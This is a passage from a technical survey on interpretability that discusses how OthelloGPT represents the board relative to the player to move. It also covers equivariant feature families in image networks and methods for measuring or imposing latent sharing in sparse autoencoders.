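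Suppose the activations contain $r$ and $p$ along two separate directions. A linear readout of the colour computes a score $\alpha r + \beta p + \gamma$ that must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when $(r, p)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. Adding these two scores cancels the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms and leaves $2\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be positive. A disc is white when $(r, p)$ is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, and these scores also add up to $2\gamma$. That requires $\gamma$ to be negative, so no linear readout can meet both conditions.

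Any such readout can get at most three of the four cases right. Standard probe training does worse if the four cases are equally common, because the logistic loss is then lowest when $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero, which gives both colours a probability of one half in every case. This fits the near-chance accuracy above.

One hidden layer removes the obstacle, because

$$c = |r + p| - 1,$$

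and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value. The nonlinear probes could therefore have worked out the colours themselves from a linear code for $r$ and $p$. The argument doesn't rule out a separate linear code for colour, but if the network had a strong one, the linear probes would have found it.

Hazineh and colleagues point out that the relative code suits the task because finding the legal moves only requires knowing which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, so with relative labels it can use one set of weights on every turn. The output doesn't require the colour either, since a move token identifies only the square, not the player.

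Both groups also found attention heads that fit this code. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. In a sample game that Hazineh and colleagues analysed, the heads in the third layer were split evenly between the two types.

### Changing a disc from mine to yours

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's prediction for that square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that legal play can't reach.

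Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. They had to make the change in several layers, possibly because later layers can still use information that earlier layers wrote.

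Hazineh and colleagues edited the model's board representation one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although probes were near their peak accuracy there. Probes could also recover the board from a one-layer model, but editing the representation did not change the moves. Relative latents from such layers may be accurate without influencing the output.

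Late in the game, the model also seems to have other ways to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the complete set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in these positions still worked, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the relative code continued to affect the model's moves.

### What a latent for "my disc on C4" shares

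A latent for "my disc on C4" is active when the player to move has a disc on C4, whether that player is Black or White. Its value therefore stays the same when both the disc colors and the player to move are swapped. Rotating the board by a half turn can change its value, because the disc on C4 moves to F5 and the latent then responds to whatever disc has moved to C4.

The matrix $R(g)$ in the invariance condition would, for the player swap, leave all the relative directions unchanged and reverse the direction for $p$. The swap changes who moves next in every position, so it acts freely, and Marchetti and colleagues' division into orbit and pose applies without exceptions. The relative board identifies the orbit, which has two members, and the player to move is the pose. A complete set of relative latents would therefore identify a position's orbit, even though each latent describes only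 one square.

An idealised dictionary with one latent for each state of each square shows how much sharing to expect. If a position has 32 discs and the labels are relative, the position and its player-swapped version activate the same 64 latents, so the sharing score is 1. With black and white labels, they share only the 32 latents for empty squares. Each also activates 32 latents that the other doesn't, so the score is 32/96, or one third.

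Other latents can also be the same on both positions even if the network doesn't use a relative frame. Nanda and colleagues found linear directions that represent whether the latest move flipped the disc on a given square. Swapping the players doesn't change which discs have just flipped, however the network represents their colours.

The representation of empty squares comes almost directly from the tokens. In the first layer, the direction encoding that a player has used a square is nearly opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A latent for "C4 is empty" may therefore only indicate that the token C4 has not yet appeared. Two transcripts that contain the same moves in a different order would share it.

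### Why exact swapped pairs are rare

The obvious test is to compare a position with its player-swapped version, but in Othello the swapped position can't occur in a game without passes. The game starts with four discs, Black moves first and each move adds one disc, so without passes Black moves when the number of discs is even and White when it is odd. A player swap changes the player to move but keeps the number of discs the same.

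Swapping the colours for a whole game doesn't solve the problem. The tokens don't encode colours, so for OthelloGPT "black" can only mean "belongs to the player who moved first". If the four starting discs had the opposite colours and White moved first, the players could choose the same squares in the same order, and the transcript would be identical. The model would receive the same input twice, and the sharing score would be 1 whatever it had learned.

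Tic-tac-toe has the same limitation, and its players never pass. X moves when the number of marks is even, and O moves when it is odd. If the board has an X in a corner and an O in the centre, swapping the marks gives another legal board, but X still moves next. Every "mine" becomes "yours" and every X becomes an O, so relative and absolute latents should both change, and this pair can't separate the two readings. If X has one more mark than O, swapping the marks gives an illegal board.

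Chess allows much closer player-swapped pairs. If we exchange the colours, reflect the board top to bottom and give the turn to the other player, the pawns still move towards the opponent's side, and the kings remain on the e-file, so castling rights carry over. The number of pieces doesn't determine who moves next, because a player can use two moves where one would do.

For example, after 1. e4 e5 White moves next. After 1. e3 e5 2. e4 the pieces stand on the same squares, but Black moves next. Swapping the colours and reflecting the board leaves this arrangement unchanged but changes whose turn it is, so the two positions form a swapped pair. The pair is not exact for a model that reads transcripts, because the move lists differ in length and wording.

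The reflection also makes sharing harder to interpret. A white knight on f3 becomes a black knight on f6, so a latent for "my knight on f3" activates on only one of the two positions. Latents for relations that can occur anywhere on the board, such as "my king is in check", can activate on both.

### Parity and tests on single squares

Because turns alternate, the parity of the token position (odd or even) usually determines the player to move. Nanda and colleagues defined their labels by odd and even moves. A latent could respond to parity alone and be active on every position with Black to move. Such a latent would raise the sharing score of any two of these positions, even if their boards were unrelated, and its activation would always differ between a position and its player-swapped version.

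Tests on single squares avoid the need for whole swapped pairs. Choose positions with, say, 20 and 21 discs, so that both players' turns occur at almost the same stage, and record how often a latent is active in each of four cases:

| What the latent detects | Black disc, Black to move | White disc, White to move | Black disc, White to move | White disc, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My disc on C4 | On | On | Off | Off |
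| A black disc on C4 | On | Off | On | Off |
| My disc on C4, only on Black's turns | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Any disc on C4 | On | On | On | On |
| Black to move | On | Off | Off | On |

The third row could result from feature splitting. The network may use a relative code while the dictionary has a separate latent for each player's turns, so swapped positions would not share these latents.

The same test works within a single game. If a black disc stays on C4 for six moves, a latent for "my disc on C4" should switch on and off with each move, while a latent for "black disc on C4" should stay on throughout.

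Discs that have changed colour since they were placed give stronger evidence than discs in corners. No move can flip a corner disc, so it always belongs to the player who placed it. If the corner token appeared one, three or five tokens before the latest move, that player is the one about to move. An attention head that looks at every second token could therefore identify the disc's owner without tracking any flips. Once a disc has changed colour, the alternation of moves is no longer enough to identify its owner.

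Passes could help distinguish latents that track parity from latents that track the player to move. The vocabulary has no token for a pass, so when one player passes, the other player's two moves appear as successive tokens. Labels based on odd and even positions are then wrong until another pass occurs. After a pass, a latent that tracks the player to move should switch from odd to even positions, or the reverse, while one that tracks parity should not.

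### How much of the relative board do dictionaries recover?

The linear probes' 99.6 per cent accuracy doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will have a latent for each relative state. An autoencoder from early 2024 had 1,024 latents and used activations from the sixth layer of a separately trained Othello model. Linear probes could classify 180 relative states well there, three for each of the 60 squares outside the centre, but only 9 of the 180 had a latent with an AUC above 0.9. An AUC above 0.9 means that, for a random pair of positions, one with the state and one without, the latent was more active on the position with the state over 90 per cent of the time.

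All nine latents detected whether a square was empty. Player-swapped positions would share them even if the model labelled pieces as black or white, so these latents are not evidence of a relative frame. Using earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the number to 33.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game. The table sets their best Othello scores, mentioned earlier, beside those for chess and for linear probes. Coverage is the average F1 score of the single best latent for each square's state, and reconstruction scores the board rebuilt from many latents:

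| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of an untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Latents of a trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that several specific latents often divide one square's state between them. Suppose a latent is active only when the mover has a disc on a particular square, but on just 35 per cent of those positions. It has perfect precision but an F1 score of 0.52. If its activations on two such positions are independent, it is active on both only about 12 per cent of the time. The sharing score can therefore be low for two positions that agree on a square, even when the network represents that square identically in both.

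Karvonen and colleagues report that interpretable latents usually represent the board relative to the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". But they took activations only from the token just before White's move, to avoid complications from the changing frame. In those positions, "my knight" and "White's knight" mean the same thing. Their scores show that the latents capture the board, but do not show whether the same latents are active on Black's turns.

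In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) later examined individual layers. They trained autoencoders with ten random seeds and, from each, selected up to 50 latents that distinguished a square's state with an AUC above 0.7. In the first layer, these latents mostly concerned corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, many concerned central squares, whose discs flip often. The 0.7 threshold is much more lenient than 0.9, and counting squares doesn't measure how many of the latents distinguish "mine" from "yours".

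Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which no later move can flip. They found most of these latents in layers 2 to 4, with some variation between seeds. Their rules label a disc as stable if it is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or surrounded by eight stable discs. These rules depend only on which squares have discs, so a player swap leaves the labels unchanged whether the network uses relative or absolute colours.

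The rules also count some discs as stable even though they can still be flipped. For example, if A1 is white, B1 is black and C1 is empty, B1 counts as stable, but White can flip it by playing C1. Some of these latents may therefore just detect filled corners and edges, a possibility that Du and colleagues raise.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies a model that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board. To explain each latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from a list of yes-or-no properties of the game. The trees reached an F1 score above 0.99 for 35.8 per cent of the autoencoder's latents in the first layer, but only 6.8 per cent in the sixth. For transcoders, the share fell from 58.1 to 1.8 per cent. Interventions confirmed that the latents affect the model's predictions, and Zhang attributes most of the unexplained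 cases to properties missing from the list.

Latents in later layers may combine several squares. For example, a move to F2 is legal if F2 is empty, F3 has an opponent's disc and F4 has one of the mover's own. A latent for this whole pattern would be invariant under a player swap, but it would look unreliable if tested on F3 or F4 alone.

### Do the 64 squares share one colour code?

Linear probes learn each of their 192 directions separately, so the method doesn't connect "my disc on C4" with "my disc on F5". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tests a probe that builds in such a connection.

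Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square $s$ (a square embedding) and a vector $f_c$ for each relative state $c$ (a colour embedding, although one of the states is "empty"). A linear map $M$ turns the activation vector $h$ into a binding matrix $B$, which records the state of every square. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

$$r_s^\top B\, f_c, \qquad \text{with } B = M(h).$$

The probe chooses the state with the highest score, using the same three colour embeddings for every square. An ideal binding matrix $B$ is the sum of 64 outer products $r_s f_c^\top$, one for each square. Each outer product is a table of every product of an entry of $r_s$ with an entry of $f_c$.

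Lee and colleagues' probe reached 99 per cent accuracy in the seventh layer with 52 numbers per square embedding and two per colour embedding. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Two numbers are enough for three states because only the differences between the states' scores affect the prediction. In the learned colour embeddings, one axis separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates the mover's discs from the opponent's.

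For a fixed square, the difference between the probe's scores for "mine" and "yours" is linear in $h$, so it corresponds to a direction in the activations. The probe assumes that this direction has the form $A r_s$, where the matrix $A$ is the same for all squares, and that the direction separating occupied from empty squares has the form $A' r_s$, where $A'$ is also shared. The same 52 numbers for a square must therefore produce both directions. The directions for different squares can still be nearly perpendicular, so the probe does not imply a single "mine" direction that a latent could detect anywhere on the board.

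The directions derived from the probe closely matched the independently trained linear probes. This match means little with 64 numbers per square, because the probe can then reproduce any set of linear probes, but with 52 it has to compress them. Lee and colleagues compared the probe with a truncated singular value decomposition of the linear probes, a standard compression method. With about the same number of parameters, the decomposition reached only 85 per cent accuracy, and it needed about 50 per cent more parameters to reach 99 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours their probe, because they trained it to classify squares, while the decomposition only approximates existing weights. Low-rank linear probes trained directly on the task would be a fairer baseline.

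To test whether the structure matters for the model's moves, they replaced one square's contribution to the binding matrix. If $c$ is the old state and $c'$ the new one, the change is

$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{c'} - f_c)^\top.$$

They converted this change back into a change in the activations and added it at every layer. On 1,000 test positions, the predicted moves matched the altered board with almost no errors, even after changes to several squares at once. They searched for the best strengths separately for each position, so a single fixed strength might work less well. Ordinary linear directions worked about equally well, so the interventions confirm that the model uses the relative board but give no reason to prefer the shared colour code.

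High probe accuracy alone is not evidence that OthelloGPT has a common colour code. In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues gave each of the 192 combinations of square and state its own random vector and represented each board as the sum of 64 of these vectors. This artificial code has no common component for "mine", yet a probe of the same type also decoded it with 99 per cent accuracy. The map $M$ can impose the shared structure itself, because 192 random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can send each to any chosen target.

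The square embeddings differ more clearly from this control. About 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours among the embeddings were also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54 per cent of the variance in the similarity of their embeddings, compared with 24 per cent for the random code and 3 per cent for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen colours. The evidence is thus better for a common board geometry than for a common colour code, though Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board in this form.

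## When does each orientation get a latent of its own?

A network can have a low sharing score and still encode a symmetry, because each orientation of a pattern may have its own latent. A set of units that detect the same pattern in different orientations is called an equivariant family. The clearest examples come from image-recognition networks, where researchers found such families among the neurons before they had sparse autoencoders.

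### Linear maps between an image and its turned copy

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a single map that predicts the representation of a transformed image from that of the original. They began with histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed representation that divides an image into cells and records the strength of edges in each direction within each cell. Reflecting the image left to right or rotating it by a half turn rearranges the same numbers, so the map is an exact permutation. A quarter turn gives only an approximate permutation, because most implementations sort edge directions into nine bins of 20 degrees, and 90 degrees is four and a half bins.

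Lenc and Vedaldi then studied AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. They inserted a learned linear layer that converts the activations on a rotated image into activations that the rest of the network can use. Without this layer, AlexNet misclassified 75 per cent of images rotated by 90 degrees, compared with 43 per cent of upright ones. The table gives the error with the learned layer inserted at each depth, and the share of channels that were approximately invariant.

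| Layer | Error on turned images with the learned map | Channels invariant under a quarter turn | Channels invariant under a left-right reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 46% | 11% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 62% |
| 4 | 49% | 26% | 89% |
| 5 | 53% | 22% | Almost 100% |

In the second layer, only about one channel in nine kept its role after a 90-degree rotation, but a linear map recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Comparing individual channels would have made the rotated images look unrelated to the originals.

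The maps did more than swap channels, however. For the hand-designed representation, the best maps predicted each number from 5 others, while in AlexNet's early layers the best maps used 25. From the third layer on, in tests with upside-down images, the maps that best restored classification were also less accurate at reproducing the activations. AlexNet's deeper layers thus keep information that a linear map can recover, but individual channels may have no exact counterpart.

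Erdogan and Lucic set the stricter condition that the powers of one learned matrix must predict the activations for every rotation. Applying the matrix twice, for example, must give the result of a half turn. In a small convolutional network trained on images of simple shapes, the matrix explained 99.3 per cent of the variance in the activations on rotated images, while assuming that rotation left the activations unchanged explained only 17.6 per cent. In a transformer trained on photographs, the figures were 98.1 and 95.0 per cent, so most of that representation was already invariant.

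### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

A linear map describes a whole layer without identifying the patterns its units detect. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten individual neurons in mixed3b, a layer of the photograph classifier InceptionV1. They rotated images that activated one of the neurons and recorded how the others responded. Each neuron responded most strongly near its preferred angle, and as one stopped responding, another started.

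Drawn curves allowed more control. Responses depended strongly on the angle of the curve but hardly on its colour or brightness, and they persisted across a wide range of radii. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used rotated drawings in the same way to test neurons that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other.

The overlap depends on how far the image turns. Cammarata and colleagues examined one curve detector and found that curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred angle strongly inhibited it. The same neuron would usually stay active after a turn of 10 degrees but not after a quarter turn.

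The rotation angle also has to be a multiple of the spacing between detectors. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, so a quarter turn would move a curve by two and a half steps, to a point halfway between two detectors. The half turn, which is five steps, is the only nontrivial rotation in C4 that would permute this family exactly.

### Family size and depth

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many other families in InceptionV1. Some contain rotated copies of a pattern, and others contain the same pattern at different sizes, in different hues or facing left and right.

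The number of members follows from the relation between orbits and stabilisers, applied to the pattern that a unit detects. With 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, complete families would have these sizes:

| Pattern | Smallest turn that reproduces it | Rotations in its stabiliser | Members of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 360° | 1 | 16 |
| Line | 180° | 2 | 8 |
| Hatched texture | 90° | 4 | 4 |
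| Circle | Any | 16 | 1 |

A circle looks the same in every orientation, so a single latent can cover all of them. An image of circles and its rotated copy may therefore have a high sharing score in a layer where an image of curves and its rotated copy have a low one.

Two symmetries can also combine. Some neurons detect one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A half turn swaps the two hues, and so does replacing each hue with its opposite. Doing both leaves the pattern unchanged, so the family has only half as many neurons as there are combinations of hue and angle.

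Later layers can merge the members of a family. InceptionV1 combines curve detectors for different angles into circle detectors, and detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector for both. Different orientations have separate units where later computation depends on orientation, and the sharing score can rise once a layer has combined those units. Olah and colleagues also found that rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, while left-right pairs become more common. A photograph and its mirror image could have different top latents in those layers and share them in later layers.

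The weights between layers are evidence that these families are more than sets of neurons with similar responses. Write $T(a)$ for the unit that detects a turned version of unit $a$'s pattern, and $W_{a \to b}$ for the weight from $a$ to $b$. Olah and colleagues found that, approximately,

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}.$$

Earlier curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. The researchers chose some of their examples because their weights were especially clean, and they note that real families can have missing members or small differences in their connections.

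They also trained a network in which half the neurons had to have 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly, but it learned counterparts of several natural families, including curve detectors and fur-direction detectors. This supports their identification of the families in InceptionV1, because they would not expect the same families to appear if they had misread those neurons.

There is some mathematical reason to expect this order. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that if a network's overall function is equivariant and its parameters are identifiable (roughly, the function determines them up to known symmetries), then some choice of parameters gives the same function with every layer equivariant. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a classifier like AlexNet, whose error rises sharply when images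 are rotated. The degree of equivariance in such networks has to be measured. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found that data augmentation, smaller model capacity and a convolutional architecture all increase it.

### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve neurons left gaps at some angles. Cammarata and colleagues noted that other neurons partly fill these gaps by responding to curves in two different orientations. Olah and colleagues could therefore have found incomplete families because they used neurons as their units of analysis.

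Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers. In mixed3b, some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron detected. The network had represented those orientations with combinations of neurons.

One of the double-curve neurons contributed mainly to three latents. Two of them each responded to one of the neuron's two orientations, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose.

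This result matters for sharing scores because an image and a copy turned by exactly the angle between the two orientations can both activate the double-curve latent. That overlap would occur because the dictionary had not fully separated two detectors, and a sparser dictionary could remove it without any change in the network. Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not measure how often they occur.

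A complete family of latents may itself be a simplification. Gorton mentions evidence that the curve latents lie on a continuous manifold. If so, the dictionary divides a continuous range of angles into pieces, and a circular feature, like those networks use for modular arithmetic, might describe the orientations better than separate latents.

### How a group crosscoder finds families

Researchers first found these families by inspecting neurons one at a time. Later in 2024, Gorton introduced the group crosscoder, which finds them by training a dictionary on an image and its transformed versions together. It extends the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues designed for comparing layers (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). A crosscoder reconstructs several activation vectors from a single set of latents, and each latent can have a different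 decoder direction for each vector.

Gorton replaced the layers with the operations of a group. Let $a(I)$ be the activation vector for image $I$ at one position. The first step is to apply every operation $g$ to the image and record $a(gI)$ at the corresponding position. The encoder then reads only the vector from the untransformed image:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,a(I) + b_e\big).$$

From these activations, the decoder reconstructs the vectors for all the versions:

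$$\hat{a}(gI) = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(g)} + b^{(g)} \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the group.}$$

Each latent thus has one decoder block $d_i^{(g)}$ for every operation. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all versions plus a sparsity penalty.

Suppose latent $i$ detects a pattern $P$. Its block for $g$ describes how the network represents $gP$. If latent $j$ detects the turned pattern $hP$, its block for $g$ describes $ghP$, which gives

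$$d_j^{(g)} = d_i^{(gh)}.$$

The two latents have the same blocks in a different order. Suppose there are four rotations, and $v_0$, $v_{90}$, $v_{180}$ and $v_{270}$ are the network's directions for a curve at four angles. A latent for the first curve has the blocks $(v_0, v_{90}, v_{180}, v_{270})$, and a latent for the second has $(v_{90}, v_{180}, v_{270}, v_0)$. If the four directions are perpendicular and equally long, the latents have a cosine similarity of 0. Shifting one latent's blocks by one place raises the similarity to 1. Gorton therefore scored each pair by the highest cosine similarity over all block orders that correspond to an operation in the group.

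The blocks also reveal a latent's own symmetry. If $hP = P$, the blocks for $g$ and $gh$ must be equal. Gorton compared blocks in this way in mixed3b and found that lines repeat after 180 degrees and curves after 360.

That study used the dihedral group with 32 operations, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 reflections. Gorton sampled ten positions from each image, favouring those with large activations and avoiding the edges. In a two-dimensional plot based on the best-match similarities, the latents formed clusters that largely agreed with the known families. In one cluster, the latents ranged gradually from sharp corners to rounded shapes.

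The evidence is qualitative. Gorton illustrated the symmetry analysis with three latents and did not report how many latents fit the expected pattern. Families looked less distinct in a similar plot for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but that plot used plain cosine similarity, which does not account for rotation. Some of the difference may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the new dictionary.

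A group crosscoder also doesn't test whether the network shares latents between orientations. Its design requires each activation $f_i$ to contribute to all 32 reconstructions, which is why Erdogan and Lucic describe the method as invariant by construction. A test of sharing would have to pass the rotated image through the encoder. For a curve, the rotated image would probably activate another latent from the same cluster, because photographs already contain curves at many angles.

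### Matching latents in an ordinary autoencoder

Ordinary autoencoders encode every version separately, so researchers can look for families by comparing activations. Gorton describes an early form of this idea, without reporting results. It lists each latent's activation on every transformed copy of every image, then compares the lists after reordering the entries for each image. The following procedure applies the idea to boards as well and adds a check of the group structure:

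1. Generate all symmetric copies of each input, and divide the orbits into a fitting set and a test set.
2. For each operation $g$ and each pair of latents, calculate the correlation between latent $i$'s activation on $x$ and latent $j$'s activation on $gx$.
3. Choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, and write $\sigma_g(i)$ for the latent assigned to $i$. Leave latents without a good match unassigned.
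4. On the test set, replace each top latent of $x$ with its match, and calculate the sharing score between the result and the top latents of $gx$.
5. Check whether the assignments combine in the same way as the operations:

$$\sigma_g\big(\sigma_h(i)\big) = \sigma_{gh}(i).$$

Suppose latents 1 to 4 detect an X in the four corners of a tic-tac-toe board, and latents 5 to 8 detect an O on the four edge squares, both in clockwise order. A board with an X in the top left corner and an O on the square to its right has these top latents as it turns:

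| Clockwise turn | Position of X | Position of O | Top latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Top left | Top edge | 1, 5 |
| 90° | Top right | Right edge | 2, 6 |
| 180° | Bottom right | Bottom edge | 3, 7 |
| 270° | Bottom left | Left edge | 4, 8 |

No two of these boards share a top latent, so the sharing score is 0 for every pair. But the quarter turn matches latent 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 1, and likewise 5 with 6, 6 with 7, 7 with 8 and 8 with 5. Replacing latents 1 and 5 with their matches gives 2 and 6, which raises the score to 1. Applying the matching twice sends 1 to 3 and 5 to 7, which agrees with the matching for the half turn.

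This orbit alone could not establish the matching. Latents 1 and 5 are always active together here, so latents 2 and 6 match latent 1 equally well. Boards from other orbits, with the O in a different place relative to the X, resolve the tie. If ties remained, the algorithm might break them differently for the quarter turn and the half turn, and the fifth step would then fail.

Part of the fifth step succeeds automatically if the data contain whole orbits and there are no ties. The correlations for an operation and its inverse then use the same pairs of boards in a different order, so the matching for a counterclockwise quarter turn is always the reverse of the clockwise one. For C4, the only informative check left is whether applying the quarter-turn matching twice gives the half-turn matching.

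Invariant latents pass this check trivially because every operation matches them with themselves. Results should therefore be reported separately for each cycle length, which is the number of quarter turns needed to return to the same latent. A latent for the number of marks has a cycle length of one. A latent for three Xs in the middle row has a cycle length of two, because one quarter turn matches it with the latent for the middle column and a second returns to the row. A latent for one corner has a cycle length of four.

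Confounds can also create false matches, for example between unrelated latents that are both active late in the game. The controls for the sharing score, such as equal piece counts and matched pairs, apply here too.

A low score also has several possible causes. One is feature splitting. If one orientation has two latents and another has only one, a one-to-one assignment leaves a latent unmatched. Researchers can instead predict each latent's activation on $gx$ from a few latents on $x$, as Lenc and Vedaldi did for channels, and check whether the resulting matrices compose in the same way as the transformations.

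Even a perfect matching does not prove that training produced the symmetry. If the input lists the contents of each square, rotating the board permutes the input numbers, so latents for single squares can match even in an untrained network. Matches between latents for larger patterns, such as an open line, are stronger evidence if an untrained network lacks them. Olah and colleagues' weight rule adds another test for latents in successive layers. The connection from latent $a$ to latent $b$ should be about as strong as the one from $\sigma_g(a)$ to $\sigma_g(b)$.

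## What changes when a dictionary is trained to share latents?

Researchers can train a dictionary so that an input and its transformed copies have to activate the same latents, instead of matching latents after training, which leaves the dictionary unchanged. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) do this with equivariant sparse autoencoders in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their first version, from November 2025, used synthetic images. They later added artificial activations with known features, images of galaxies and images of single blood cells.

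Dictionaries were trained to share latents in order to find features that help with later tasks, such as classification. This training also gives symmetric inputs similar latents, so a high sharing score doesn't mean what it does in an ordinary dictionary.

### Same strengths, different directions

Work on sparse autoencoders usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation vector as a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i(x)$ of that feature on the input:

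$$h(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i.$$

Erdogan and Lucic extend the hypothesis to symmetric data. They assume that an operation $g$ leaves the strengths unchanged and moves every direction by the same linear map, which gives the relation used earlier for invariant latents, with $M_g$ in place of $R(g)$:

$$h(gx) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,M_g v_i = M_g\,h(x).$$

For C4, a single matrix $M$ represents the quarter turn, and $M^p$ represents $p$ quarter turns. D4 needs a second matrix $R$ for a reflection, and combining the two gives all eight operations. Erdogan and Lucic train these matrices separately from the autoencoder.

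In the earlier tic-tac-toe example, an ordinary dictionary had a separate latent for an X in each of the four corners. An equivariant dictionary needs the number $p$ and one latent for "X in a corner", which has the direction for the top left corner. Multiplying that direction by $M$ once gives the direction for the top right corner.

Because $M$ is learned, the method can adapt to the network. If the activations hardly change when the image turns, $M$ will be close to the identity matrix.

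### How well does one matrix fit?

The hypothesis is a claim about the original network, and the fit of $M$ tests it without any dictionary. The first two columns of numbers are the values given earlier, and the last column follows from them:

| Network | Variance explained by the learned matrix | Variance explained by the identity | Share of the identity's error that the matrix removes |
|---|---|---|---|
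| Convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |

In the transformer, the identity map leaves only 5 per cent of the variance unexplained. Most of the information about orientation must be in that 5 per cent, and $M$ leaves more than a third of it unexplained. The score of 0.981 is therefore a poor measure of how well a linear map describes the effect of a rotation.

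The convolutional result is much stronger, but the setup favoured it. Erdogan and Lucic trained that network as an autoencoder on images with random quarter turns. It had to reproduce each image in its given orientation, so it needed to retain the pose, and every orientation appeared equally often in training. For the transformer, they used pretrained weights and left them unchanged. Neither network resembles OthelloGPT, which was not trained to reproduce rotated inputs.

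### Three losses that impose sharing

The autoencoder needs a reference version of each input, like the canonical form of a tic-tac-toe board. Call this version $x$. From the activation vector of any transformed version $gx$, the encoder computes latents $z(gx)$ and the decoder produces a vector $\hat{h}(gx)$. Three losses push the results for different versions together:

| Loss | What training brings together |
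|---|---|
| Canonical reconstruction | The decoded vector $\hat{h}(gx)$ and the reference activation $h(x)$ |
| Latent invariance | The latents $z(gx)$ and $z(x)$ |
| Output invariance | The decoded vectors $\hat{h}(gx)$ and $\hat{h}(x)$ |

The two invariance losses also need a reconstruction term, because latents that were identical for every input would satisfy them perfectly. Erdogan and Lucic gave the invariance term a weight of 1.

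The decoder now produces the vector for the reference version, whichever version the encoder received. To rebuild the activation for $p$ quarter turns, they multiply the result by the matrix:

$$h(g^p x) \approx M^p\,\hat{h}(g^p x).$$

Only the latent invariance loss directly requires shared latents. Suppose latents 12 and 40 have the same decoder direction, and the encoder uses 12 for upright images and 40 for turned ones. The decoded vectors are identical, so the other two losses do not penalize this, but the sharing score is 0. The same problem can occur without duplicate directions if the dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, because different sets of latents can add up to nearly the same vector.

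### Artificial activations with known features

For a toy model, Erdogan and Lucic built 16-dimensional activation vectors from 8 to 32 true features. Each feature had one direction for each pose, so 32 features with four poses gave 128 directions in 16 dimensions. The autoencoders could use three latents at a time.

They measured reconstruction error as the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. To measure recovery, they matched the learned directions one to one with the true ones and averaged the cosine similarities. To measure detection, they selected the one or four latents whose activations differ most between inputs with and without a feature, trained a logistic probe on them, and reported the F1 score.

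The equivariant autoencoders reconstructed the vectors worse than the other methods but recovered and detected the features better. The other methods included ordinary autoencoders, wider versions of them, and group crosscoders, which also give all versions of an input the same latents. The equivariant autoencoders used far fewer parameters than the wider autoencoders or the group crosscoders. The methods ranked similarly whether each feature had 8, 16 or 32 poses.

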